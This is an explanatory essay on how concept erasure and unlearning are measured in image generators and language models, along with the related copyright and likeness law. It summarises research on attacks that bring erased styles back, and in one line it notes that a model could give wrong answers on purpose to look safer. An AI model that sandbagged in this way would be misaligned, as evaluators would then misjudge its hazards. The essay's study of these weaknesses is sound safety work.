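Most artists who want their work left out have to rely on opt-outs. In December 2022 Stability AI agreed to respect them when training Stable Diffusion 3. Artists could register works through *Have I Been Trained?*, a search tool from the company Spawning, which had counted 80 million opted-out works by March 2023. Most came through platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock rather than from artists searching for their own pictures. OpenAI promised its own tool, Media Manager, by 2025 but missed that date.

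Opt-outs have thus kept a large number of pictures out of at least one company's plans for training. That helps artists who object to the training itself, but it shows much less about whether opting out prevents imitation. An opt-out usually covers a particular copy of a picture, often identified by its web address, so a repost elsewhere can still end up in the training data. Opting out also doesn't change models that people have already downloaded. To find out whether it makes a model worse at imitating an artist's style, a company would have to train two versions, with and without the artist's pictures, and compare what they produce when prompted with the artist's name. Dai and Gifford's results suggest that in a large collection the difference may be small, at least for a style that other artists share.

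### Deciding where the target ends

Anyone who filters training data has to decide how broadly to define the target, and a filter can easily remove harmless material too. O'Brien and colleagues found that the *Deep Ignorance* filter had removed harmless documents, including an article about a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and advice on protecting software from being copied. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it caught were relevant.

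A better classifier would spare the basketball article. It is harder to say whether it should spare some of the other removed documents, such as a study of patients with hepatitis B and an explanation of why doctors combine antibiotics. These are ordinary medicine, but they involve some of the same biology as the hazardous papers. The classifier gives each document a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for removal. A threshold of 0.0105, the one used for the weak filter, removed about 5% of the later training mixture, while 0.5 removed 2%. Nothing in the documents determines which threshold is right, and O'Brien and colleagues say they didn't try to settle the boundary and took WMDP as their target.

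With an artist such as Rutkowski, it is unclear which pictures besides his own should be left out. Fans post imitations with his name in the caption, and excluding those seems reasonable if the aim is to stop prompts with his name from producing his style. Other fantasy painters use similar light and colour without copying anyone. Their pictures also carry part of the style, but leaving them out would exclude other artists' work because it resembles his, and some of those artists may want to be included.

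Ordinary chemistry poses a different problem because documents that are harmless alone can be hazardous together. Suppose that making a toxic substance requires three facts, each from a different branch of chemistry. A classifier that checks one document at a time has no basis for flagging any of them. Marking all three as hazardous would remove chemistry that students and manufacturers use every day.

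Combination can also help the developer, because removing any one of the three facts is enough if the model can't work it out. Suppose the filter knows what to look for and catches 98% of the relevant documents, with independent errors. If each fact appears in only one document, the chance that all three get through is

$$0.02^3 = 0.000008$$

If each appears in 100 documents, the chance that at least one copy of every fact gets through is

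$$(1 - 0.98^{100})^3 \approx 0.65$$

A developer does best to leave out of training the rarest fact that an attacker can't do without, such as the structure of the smallpox virus, and to keep common chemistry, such as the properties of household chemicals. This approach doesn't work for a painter's style, which has no single indispensable part. Every painting shows some of the brushwork, colour and light, so a model can learn them from whichever pictures are left.

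## How removal is measured and where the measurements mislead

Whether a developer filters the training data or edits the finished model, checking the result takes two measurements. The first is how much of the target the model can still produce. The second is how much it has lost of what it was meant to keep, which is needed because a model that answered every prompt with grey noise would score perfectly on the first.

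### Scoring a style

Researchers have no direct measure of whether a picture is in Van Gogh's style, so they rely on indirect measures, such as classifiers. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-recognition network fine-tuned on paintings from the WikiArt collection. The network assigns every picture to one of 129 classes, and a picture counts as a Van Gogh if it is assigned to his class.

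The resulting percentages are easy to misread. When Xiang and colleagues prompted the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 for Van Goghs, the classifier recognised only 76% of the images. SPM, which erases with a small adapter, lowered that to 42%. This is a reduction of about 45%, not 58%, because the classifier already missed 24% of the images before any erasure. The classifier also assigns every picture to one of its 129 classes, whatever the picture shows, and it can't score an artist who isn't among them, which rules out most living illustrators.

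Another score is the CLIP similarity between generated images and a phrase such as "a painting in the style of Van Gogh". Researchers measure it before and after erasure and count a drop as success. But CLIP was trained on whole pictures and their captions, so the score can depend on cypresses and starry skies as well as on brushwork. If an erasure method replaces a starry sky with a blank wall painted in the same thick strokes, the score can drop even though the style remains.

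CLIP similarity can also miss differences between erasers. *A Concept is More Than a Word* compares UCE with AGE, an eraser that, like ESD, works on the model's noise predictions. After each had erased ten celebrities, CLIP similarity to the real people was almost identical, at 60.6 and 60.7. But on the multimodal judge's 100-point scale for resemblance, UCE's pictures scored 4.5 and AGE's scored 18.8.

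Other metrics measure how much a picture has changed. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) applies several of them to seven artists' styles. The style descriptor in the table comes from a network built to compare styles, and the texture measure compares statistics of colour and local brushwork. CAPE, the paper's own method, suppresses a style during generation without changing the model's weights.

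| Method | Fall in CLIP similarity | Change in style descriptor | Change in texture | Requested objects still recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 4.88 | 0.274 | 0.108 | 97.3% |
| ESD-x | 4.30 | 0.366 | 0.097 | 93.4% |
| CAPE | 3.01 | 0.248 | 0.149 | 97.5% |

Each method scores best on one of the three style measures, so a paper's choice of measure can make any of them look best. All three measures also give better scores to damaged pictures, because damage counts as change.

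Perceptual distance has the same weakness. The usual version, LPIPS, compares a neural network's responses to two pictures, and a larger value means they look more different. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) erases the styles of Van Gogh and Kelly McKernan and treats a large distance as a sign of strong removal. But the distance would also be large if the erasure damaged the picture's content, for example by removing the trees from an olive grove.

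Zhang and colleagues try to correct for this by adding a reference picture in the same style but with different content, such as a Van Gogh harbour:

$$C_{\text{style}} = \mathrm{LPIPS}(\text{edited}, \text{reference}) - \mathrm{LPIPS}(\text{original}, \text{reference})$$

If the original olive grove image is at a distance of 0.60 from the harbour image and the edited one is at 0.72, the score is 0.12. Subtracting the original distance accounts for the two images having different subjects. But an eraser that ruins the picture can also raise the score, because noise would be further from the harbour image too. A second reference image, with the same content in another style, is meant to detect such damage, but the main comparison leaves out the score based on it and instead checks whether CLIP still recognises the objects.

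Human raters can distinguish missing content from missing style, but they are unreliable at identifying the artist. In the ESD user study, they were almost as confident that genuine works by a similar artist were by the target artist as they were about the unedited model's imitations. A middling score could therefore indicate either a successful imitation or a genuine work by someone else.

### When another model is the judge

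Large multimodal models are replacing human raters because they can rate thousands of pictures. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify the style of each picture. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a smaller open model to check whether a picture from the edited generator still showed the target, giving it three pictures from the unedited generator as examples.

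They first tested this judge on pictures in five broad styles, including Impressionism and Ukiyo-e. It recognised the style in 82.5% of the pictures that had it and wrongly reported it in 4.7% of those that didn't. Suppose these rates also held for a single artist, and an eraser left the style in 2% of pictures. The judge would report

$$0.02 \times 0.825 + 0.98 \times 0.047 \approx 0.063$$

or about 6%, and nearly three quarters of those reports would be false alarms. A perfect eraser would still appear to fail 4.7% of the time. Differences of one or two points between good methods therefore mean little with this judge.

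The judge may also assess something other than what the researchers intended. One of the benchmark's prompts was for a picture of Édouard Manet himself, sitting at an outdoor café. The judge was supposed to check whether the image still showed Manet's style, but the reasons it gave for a positive result included the man's beard, hat and seated pose.

A judge's scores for different people may not be comparable either. After AGE erased ten celebrities from a model, the model's pictures of those ten scored 18.8 for resemblance, while its pictures of fifteen others it was supposed to keep scored 7.0. AGE may have damaged the faces it was meant to keep more than the ones it was meant to erase. The judge may also recognise some faces more easily than others, and these two averages can't show which explanation is right.

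### Scoring hazardous knowledge

The standard score for hazardous knowledge is accuracy on multiple-choice questions such as WMDP's, and a model can earn points on these by elimination. If it can always rule out two of the four options because they sound wrong, it will score 50% by guessing between the others. The formula that corrects for guessing would credit it with knowing

$$k = \frac{0.50 - 0.25}{0.75} \approx 33\%$$

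of the answers, although it may not know any. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model beat chance only when it could compare the options.

In a fill-in test, the researcher calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This stops the model from comparing options but can penalise long answers. If the right answer is a technical name of five tokens, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, the whole name has a probability of $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. A wrong answer of one token with a probability of 0.4 would then be chosen instead. Averaging the probability over the tokens fixes this example, but a model that has learned a fact under another name can still get no credit.

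In open-ended tasks, the model writes a full answer and a person or another model grades it. A full answer is closest to what an attacker would want, but the grade may reflect fluency more than knowledge, as may be true of Hu and colleagues' scores.

Partial credit can also overstate how often a model gets a whole procedure right. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each step of a ten-step laboratory procedure right, a grader who marks the steps separately will give it 90% on average, but the whole procedure will be right only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time. A flawed answer is also more useful to an expert attacker, who might correct the mistakes quickly, than to a novice, who might be unable to find them.

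Moonshot's hacking test avoids this problem because a computer can run the exploit to check whether it works, but it can't check a recipe for a pathogen that way.

### A thousand prompts without a failure

Suppose a company erases an artist's style, tries 1,000 random prompts with the artist's name and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

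$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

A clean run therefore puts the failure rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. With only 50 prompts, the limit would be about 6%.

The calculation assumes that the company notices every failure. If its detector misses 17.5% of them, as Moon and colleagues' judge did in its test, the limit rises to about 0.36%. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what users type. According to Moon and colleagues, the papers that introduced ESD and UCE used one prompt per concept in their numerical tests, and the MACE paper used five. Generating more pictures from the same prompt doesn't show how the model responds to different wording. Moon and colleagues instead had a language model write about 10,000 varied prompts for each target.

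Even a perfect random sample of prompts can't show how likely someone is to find a failure by searching for one. If one prompt in a million brings back the target, a test of 1,000 random prompts will miss it 99.9% of the time. An attacker instead uses the model's errors to work towards a prompt that succeeds.

In Xiang and colleagues' tests, models treated with the erasers AdvUnlearn and STEREO produced no recognisable Van Goghs from ordinary prompts, but attacks could still bring the style back. Against AdvUnlearn, the attack that learns a made-up word, Concept Inversion, succeeded 44% of the time, and TINA+, which uses no text and works back from a picture to a way of generating it, succeeded 68% of the time. STEREO, which repeatedly searches for prompts that bring the target back and trains against them, held Concept Inversion to 4%, but TINA+ still succeeded 46% of the time.

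### Two accounts of what erasure does

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, ask what has happened inside a model that no longer draws the target on request. The team includes Gandikota and Bau, who helped to design ESD, and Pham, who helped to break it. They propose two accounts:

- In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw the target, but the prompt no longer steers it there.
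- In destruction-based removal, the target becomes improbable whatever the prompt. The name still steers the model towards it, but the model ends up drawing the nearest thing it can.

To find out which account fits, Lu and colleagues erased ten kinds of object and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol with seven methods. Besides searching for prompts and embeddings that bring the target back, they used several tests that need no search. In one, they covered part of a picture of the target and had the model fill in the gap. In another, the original model began a picture and the erased model finished it. They also added extra noise after each denoising step, so that the picture could wander away from the path the eraser had set:

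$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = (\tilde{x}_t - \alpha\epsilon_D) + \eta\epsilon$$

The bracketed term is the usual denoising step, $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, and $\eta$ sets the noise's strength. Lu and colleagues ran this several times and kept the picture that CLIP rated closest to the target. The abstract of the published version adds a test with classifier guidance, in which a classifier steers the picture towards the target during generation.

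The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the target. In the third test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps. The last column is the classifier's accuracy on concepts that the eraser was not supposed to remove.

| Method | Name in the prompt | Made-up word | Begun by the original | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
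| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

RECE repeats UCE's kind of edit on embeddings that still produce the target. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model to be better at the target, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original weights.

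All seven methods look successful when the prompt simply names the target, with at most 4.4% of pictures showing it. In the other tests, UCE and both versions of ESD fit the avoidance account, while gradient ascent comes closest to destruction. Others give mixed results. STEREO and Task Vector both resist made-up words, but STEREO often completes a picture that the original model has begun, and Task Vector filled in a covered part of *The Starry Night* with a recognisable Van Gogh.

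The models also differed in what they produced in place of the target. As Lu and colleagues strengthened the erasure, gradient ascent and Task Vector came to produce a consistent replacement, as the destruction account predicts, while ESD's images became more varied. Lu and colleagues concede that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent replacement too.

Some of these tests are better evidence than others. In the gap-filling test, the classifier looked at the whole picture, including the real part that was never covered. It found the target in 61.7% of pictures even after gradient ascent, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model, so the score mostly reflects the uncovered part. Likewise, a picture begun by the original model already contains some of the target when the erased model takes over. The noise test adds nothing that resembles the target, but keeping the best of several attempts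 raises its success rate. Even so, it brought back a church in cases where both kinds of search had failed.

The last column shows that the models that resisted best were also the worst at drawing unrelated things. This complicates the destruction account, because part of their resistance may come from general damage. Lu and colleagues had no model that had never trained on the target, so they can't say how low the scores should be if the target were gone.

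VisualErase suggests that a model can resist attacks without losing much picture quality. Xiang and colleagues made pairs of pictures, a Van Gogh and a realistic version of the same scene, and trained the model to turn the first into the second with and without a prompt. None of seven attacks then recovered the style, and picture quality on ordinary prompts stayed close to the original model's. That is an impressive result for one style, but Xiang and colleagues also designed TINA+, the hardest of the seven attacks, and their eraser trains the text-free predictions that TINA+ exploits. None of the attacks changes the model's weights, so the results don't show whether further training would bring the style back.

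### Edited weights can reveal the request

A company that honours a takedown request may not want to reveal who made it. In October 2026, Deng, Li and colleagues showed in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that an outsider can often identify the person. The outsider needs the original weights, the edited weights and a list of candidate names that includes the right one. Their program, TRACER, doesn't generate any pictures, and the outsider doesn't need to know which erasure method the company used.

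It starts from the difference between the two sets of weights, $\Delta W = W' - W$, and looks for the names that this difference affects most. A simplified score for a name $c$ is

$$\phi(c) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\,\tau(c) \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2\,\lVert \tau(c) \rVert^2}$$

In the small UCE example, where each embedding has two numbers, erasing Van Gogh changed the weights from $(2, 3)$ to $(2, 0)$, so $\Delta W = (0, -3)$. "Painting", at $(1, 0)$, scores zero because the edit doesn't affect it. "Van Gogh painting", at $(1, 1)$, scores $9/18 = 0.5$. The unprotected artist, at $(1, 0.8)$, scores nearly as high, 0.39, because the edit damaged that artist's style as well.

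TRACER combines such evidence from every changed matrix and gives less weight to directions that most names share. It chooses the best candidate name, sets aside the part of the change that this name accounts for, and searches for another name to account for the rest. This makes it less likely to mistake a damaged neighbour for a second target. It stops when the remaining candidates no longer stand out, which also gives the number of erased names.

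For artists' styles, Deng and colleagues counted a result as correct only if TRACER identified every erased style and no others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, it did so every time except when ESD had erased ten styles together, where it succeeded 92% of the time. Comparing pictures from before and after erasure worked much less well. In a test where ESD had erased five objects, this method found only 16% of them, even when given the number of targets.

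Deng and colleagues left faces out of their study because the erasure methods they tried also damaged other content, so the risk to someone who wants their likeness removed quietly is still untested. The harm would be greatest for such a person, since the edit could point to the face they wanted to hide.

TRACER might help an artist check that a company had edited the model in response to a request, but it wouldn't show that the edit worked. When one style had been erased, it identified the target equally reliably for ESD and STEREO, although the two methods differ greatly in how well they resist attack. The experiments covered only image and video generators. In a language model, hazardous knowledge may have no single name to put on the list, and developers often announce such removals anyway.

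### What else the model lost

Erasing one artist's style can also remove the styles of similar artists. To measure this, Moon and colleagues took the 100 dictionary entries closest to each target according to CLIP, generated ten pictures for each entry and counted how many still matched it. In their published examples, erasing Van Gogh with ESD reduced the count for Manet from ten to four and for Renoir from nine to one. With UCE, the counts were eight for Manet and nine for Renoir. The damage extended beyond painters, as ESD also reduced the count for Darwin from nine to one.

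The benchmark also tested whether a model still drew the rest of a prompt after a style was erased. One prompt asked for a tabletop in Cézanne's style with a jug, some rosemary and a leather book. After UCE erased Cézanne, the picture still contained all four objects. After Selective Amnesia, it contained none of them, although a test for Cézanne's style alone could have counted that picture as a success. None of the seven erasers was best on every measure.

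Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts that combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials. The unedited models drew the things that erasure was meant to preserve about 92% of the time. After erasure, the models drew them 53% to 68% of the time, and the losses were worst for concepts close to the target. The targets still appeared in 23% to 35% of pictures. When a method erased a broad category such as vehicles, narrower prompts for cars often still worked. An erased object's properties could also move to other objects. In one example, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produced two blue plants and no couch.

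That benchmark contains no styles, and the pattern of damage seems to differ for styles. For each target, Zhang and colleagues chose 24 other concepts, eight closely related, eight moderately and eight distantly, and measured each group's share of the total damage. If damage didn't depend on distance, each group's share would be a third.

| Target | Damage to close concepts | Damage to distant concepts |
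|---|---|---|
| Objects | 39.4% | 29.4% |
| Artists' styles | 34.5% | 32.5% |

Erasing a style does almost as much damage to distant concepts as to close ones, so a list of protected painters like the one UCE uses would miss much of the damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the effect of the edit is spread across many layers. They moved one cross-attention layer at a time from an erased model into the original and measured how much each one suppressed the target. The most influential of the 16 layers accounted for 72% of the effect for celebrities, 26% for objects and 21% for styles. An eraser could in principle remove a celebrity's face by changing very little, but removing a style requires changing many layers that also help to draw everything else.

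Shi and colleagues' method, NLCE, tries to protect concepts closely related to the target by finding them automatically and restoring their embeddings after suppressing the target. They tested it on dog breeds, which closely resemble one another. After they removed ten breeds at once, the model could still draw the other breeds 10% of the time with UCE, 1.5% with MACE and 92% with NLCE. With NLCE, however, the erased breeds still appeared in 27% of the pictures generated from prompts that asked for them.

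To rank methods, they combine the two results in a harmonic mean. If $a$ is the share of target pictures that no longer show the target and $r$ is the share of other concepts kept, the score is

$$H = \frac{2ar}{a + r}$$

NLCE gets a combined score of 81.5%. A method that removed every trace of the ten breeds and kept 69% of the others would score almost the same. An artist and a biosecurity team might choose differently between those two models, but neither could use the combined score to decide.

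Average scores can also hide the side effects of removing hazardous knowledge, so a developer who reported only the average could call them negligible. RMU roughly halved Zephyr-7B's virology score on MMLU but lowered its overall score by only one point. If each of the 57 subjects counted equally, virology's 26.5-point fall would lower the average by only $26.5/57$, or less than half a point.

Deciding which losses count as damage is also harder for hazardous knowledge than for style. If removing Van Gogh's style also removes Manet's, the eraser is at fault, because the two are plainly different artists. But an attacker would need some ordinary virology, so a better score on harmless virology might mean that the unlearning was more careful or that some of the hazardous knowledge is still there.

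### Failures the two fields share

Several verification failures occur in both fields, though they look different in practice:

| Failure | Image generators | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The test uses the same kind of request as the unlearning | The artist's name stops working, but a made-up word brings back the style | Plain questions stop working, but added text brings back the answers |
| The score rewards damage | A ruined picture counts as an erased style | Gibberish counts as ignorance |
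| An average hides a local loss | Overall picture quality holds up while Renoir disappears | General knowledge holds up while virology disappears |
| Random prompts stand in for an attacker | Ordinary prompts fail, but optimised ones succeed | A single attempt fails, but repeated ones succeed |

Other failures are specific to image generators. Similarity scores confuse an artist's style with the artist's usual subjects, and a classifier can't recognise a painter who wasn't in its training data. Researchers have shown that edited weights can reveal what was removed, but so far only in image and video generators. However, artists can look at the pictures and judge whether a score makes sense.

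Removal is much harder to check for hazardous knowledge than for an artist's style. Most people can't tell a correct answer about a pathogen from a plausible wrong one, and those who can must not carry out the procedure to confirm it. The result also depends on how closely a stand-in test, such as the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP, tracks the real hazard. A model can sometimes find the right answer by eliminating the other options, so its score may overstate what it knows. It may also have learned to give wrong answers on purpose, which would make it look safer than it is.

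## What should prove that a style or likeness takedown has worked

After an erasure, a company may be able to show that prompts containing an artist's name produce the artist's style in a few percent of pictures instead of most of them. Whether that is enough depends on what the artist had grounds to ask for. The law protects a painting, a style and a face differently, and some objections concern the training data rather than the pictures the model generates.

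### What the law protects

Copyright protects particular works. If an image generator produces a near-copy of one of Greg Rutkowski's dragon paintings, he may have a claim. But copyright doesn't stop anyone from making a new dragon picture with his kind of light and brushwork. In July 2024, in the first part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of people's faces and voices, but advised against extending that law to artistic style.

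Style can still matter indirectly. American courts allow some copying without permission as fair use, and one factor they weigh is harm to the market for the original. The Copyright Office argued in a later part of its report, released as a draft in May 2025, that imitating an artist's style could cause such harm even if no imitation copied a particular work. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about training language models on books, called market substitution "undoubtedly the single most important" factor. However, the authors who sued had no empirical proof of harm, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). An artist making this argument would need evidence of lost sales and commissions, which a style classifier can't supply.

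Faces and voices have more protection, though it varies by place. Many American states let people control commercial uses of their likeness, and in 2024 Tennessee created a right that also covers the voice. In Europe people can also rely on data protection law, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data. But Bogen and colleagues point out that there is still debate over how the right to erasure applies to trained models, and that a request to delete training data may be unrelated to what a model produces.

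The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give everyone in the United States a property right in their voice and visual likeness. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, YouTube and TikTok support it, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

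Under the bill, a digital replica has to be computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular person. A photorealistic fake of Brad Pitt would count, but a loose watercolour of him or a new landscape in somebody's style probably wouldn't. A company could be liable for a product primarily designed to imitate a specific person without permission, or advertised for that purpose, but not just because its general-purpose model can make replicas. A LoRA add-on trained on one actor's face seems to be such a product, while Stable Diffusion doesn't.

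Under the bill, websites that host users' uploads would have to remove a replica after a valid notice to avoid liability, along with later uploads whose digital fingerprint matches it. A fingerprint identifies one particular piece of material, so a newly generated picture of the same face wouldn't match. The bill would help people take down individual fakes, but it wouldn't require the developer of a general model to stop it from generating new ones.

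The Take It Down Act, already in force, also targets pictures on websites. Platforms must remove intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes and copies, within 48 hours of a request, according to a notice from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the Hays Post (2026). Newsroom America reports that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026.

Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology itself. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Masnick (2026), who thinks people should shun such tools, argues that the law is far too broad and pretty clearly unconstitutional. If the law survives the challenge, a developer may need evidence of what its model can do as well as a record of the pictures a website has removed.

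### Whether weights can contain a copy

Copyright law could require changes inside a model if the weights count as copies of the works used in training. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached different conclusions about whether they do.

In the London case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, so the court never decided whether unlicensed training infringes copyright (University of London, *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law*, 2026). Getty's remaining copyright argument was that Stability AI had imported an infringing copy by offering the weights for download in Britain. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*,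 2025). But she ruled that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025). In her view, exposing a model to copies during training doesn't make the model a copy.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics in response to very simple prompts, such as asking for the refrain of a named song. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court concluded that the texts were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. The court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models and that nobody needed to establish exactly how memorisation works. It counted the lyrics both in the models and in their answers as reproductions. According to Meese (2025), *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI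 for unauthorised reproduction*, the exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training material but not the training itself.

The evidence also differed between the two cases, whose rulings The Decoder calls a direct contradiction. GEMA could show that a model output whole lyrics. In the Getty case, an expert report quoted in Creative Bloq's *Is the Getty vs Stability AI ruling the final blow to artists?* described diffusion models as learning the statistics of patterns rather than storing their training data. A model can memorise some works and not others. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested Stable Diffusion on 350,000 of its most duplicated training pictures and recovered about a hundred near-copies. The Copyright Office's 2025 draft fits this finding because it makes the answer depend on whether a model has retained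 substantial protected expression from the work in question.

The disagreement matters little for a style but more for a memorised painting. Copyright doesn't protect a style as such, so neither ruling gives an artist a claim to have one removed from the weights. On the London view, the weights are not a copy of the painting, so the developer only has to suppress it, meaning stop the model from producing it. On the Munich view, the copy in the weights is itself an infringement, so blocking the painting's title might not be enough if a made-up word could still bring the painting back. The developer would then need evidence of removal. GEMA needed only simple prompts, so it's unclear how hard a court would expect anyone to search for the painting.

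Getty also dropped its claim about particular generated pictures after Stability suppressed them by blocking the prompts that produced them. This kind of block works only on the service that Stability runs itself.

Both losing parties have sought to appeal. Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which the judge said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, but it can't settle the training claim that Getty withdrew. Preiss and Hersey (2025) report in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'* that OpenAI's appeal looks set to focus on memorisation.

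An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. If the court agrees, developers will have a reason to suppress copied text however judges rule on model weights.

### When outputs share only a "look"

In 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI and other companies. Several research teams have since tried to erase McKernan's style from image models. The artists argue, among other things, that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of its training pictures. They cited a remark by Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick found this theory plausible enough for the copyright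 claims to continue. He ruled only on whether the artists had described a valid claim, leaving the technical facts to be proved later.

Mostaque's figures of two gigabytes for roughly two billion training pictures leave about one byte per picture. That is too little for ordinary compression, since the colour of a single pixel normally takes three bytes. The model therefore can't hold copies of most of its training pictures, though Carlini and colleagues showed that it holds some. An artist who says that the weights contain their paintings needs evidence about those specific paintings.

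A newer case raises the question of style more directly. In July 2026, EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, sued Stability, Runway AI, DeviantArt and another company over about 104,000 pictures. The first three asked the court to dismiss the claims on 12 October. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, Stability argues that the generated pictures share only a photographic "look", such as white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. It also argues that the training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that users rather than Stability make the pictures.

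The companies have given notice of a hearing on 11 January 2027, and the court had not ruled on the motions when PayAuthors described them. A painter's style is more personal than the conventions of a car catalogue, but copyright doesn't protect a style just because it is recognisable. If the judge accepts the argument about a look, artists will find it harder to use copyright to make a developer erase a style, even if they can prove that the developer trained on their work. They could still object to the training, but that claim wouldn't be decided by testing the model's pictures.

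### Deletion, delisting and reasonable efforts

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about facial recognition, to delete the models it had developed with users' pictures. American copyright law also lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include a model if its weights count as an infringing copy.

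If a company deletes the whole model, no style score is needed to prove that the takedown worked. But the model also learned from thousands of other people's data, and Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to delete a model at one person's request. An order requiring Stability to delete Stable Diffusion would also leave the copies on other people's computers. A remedy can instead target the training files. When Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy pirated copies of books but did not have to delete its models.

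Search engines offer a precedent for suppression. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask Google to remove certain links from the results for their name. The page stays online, and other searches can still find it. ESD-x similarly stops an artist's name from working in prompts but leaves much of the style in the weights. The court accepted imperfect suppression in 2019, when it ruled that Google didn't have to remove links worldwide but had to prevent or at least "seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching them by searching for the name.

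The comparison doesn't fully excuse developers. A search engine points to a page that someone else published, and deleting the page would affect that publisher's freedom of expression. The developer of an image generator trained the model that makes the imitations, so it is reasonable to expect more from the developer.

Bogen and colleagues recommend judging a developer that relies on unlearning by whether it made reasonable best efforts. They doubt that any unlearning method will deliver full legal compliance, and they compare generative models to personal computers, which people can use to commit fraud or to write a Broadway musical. A developer can't anticipate everything that users will do with a picture. The best-efforts standard suits imitations of style, because a hobbyist can cheaply teach a model the style again even after perfect removal. But without agreed tests, a company could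 claim it had met the standard by blocking only the exact spelling of a name, even if every misspelling still worked.

### What companies do when someone objects

Companies that run their own image generators mostly use refusals and filters. OpenAI designed DALL·E 3, released in 2023, to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. When it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it kept a refusal for individual living artists but allowed the styles of whole studios. A rule based on artists' names evidently leaves a lot of room for imitation, since users then made enormous numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, whose co-founder Hayao Miyazaki is alive and closely identified with that style.

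Public figures have also obtained quick changes. After OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in autumn 2025, users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and issued a joint statement with Cranston and SAG-AFTRA. It also paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at the request of his estate. A person can learn from such an announcement that the company has acted, but not how often the new safeguard fails.

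For open models, the sites that host add-ons may matter more than the original developer. In 2025 CivitAI, where Lykon had posted the Rutkowski add-on, banned content depicting real people after pressure from payment companies. That makes add-ons for a celebrity's face harder to find, although people can still share them elsewhere. The ban did not cover artists' styles.

### A graded standard

The evidence for a takedown should depend on what the person objects to and how much harm a single failure can do.

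| Objection | What the developer should have to show |
|---|---|
| Imitations of a style | The artist's name no longer makes imitations noticeably more common, including when users reword the request |
| Realistic fakes of a face or voice | The same, with tests of indirect descriptions and uploaded photographs or recordings |
| Intimate fakes | The safeguards also withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them |
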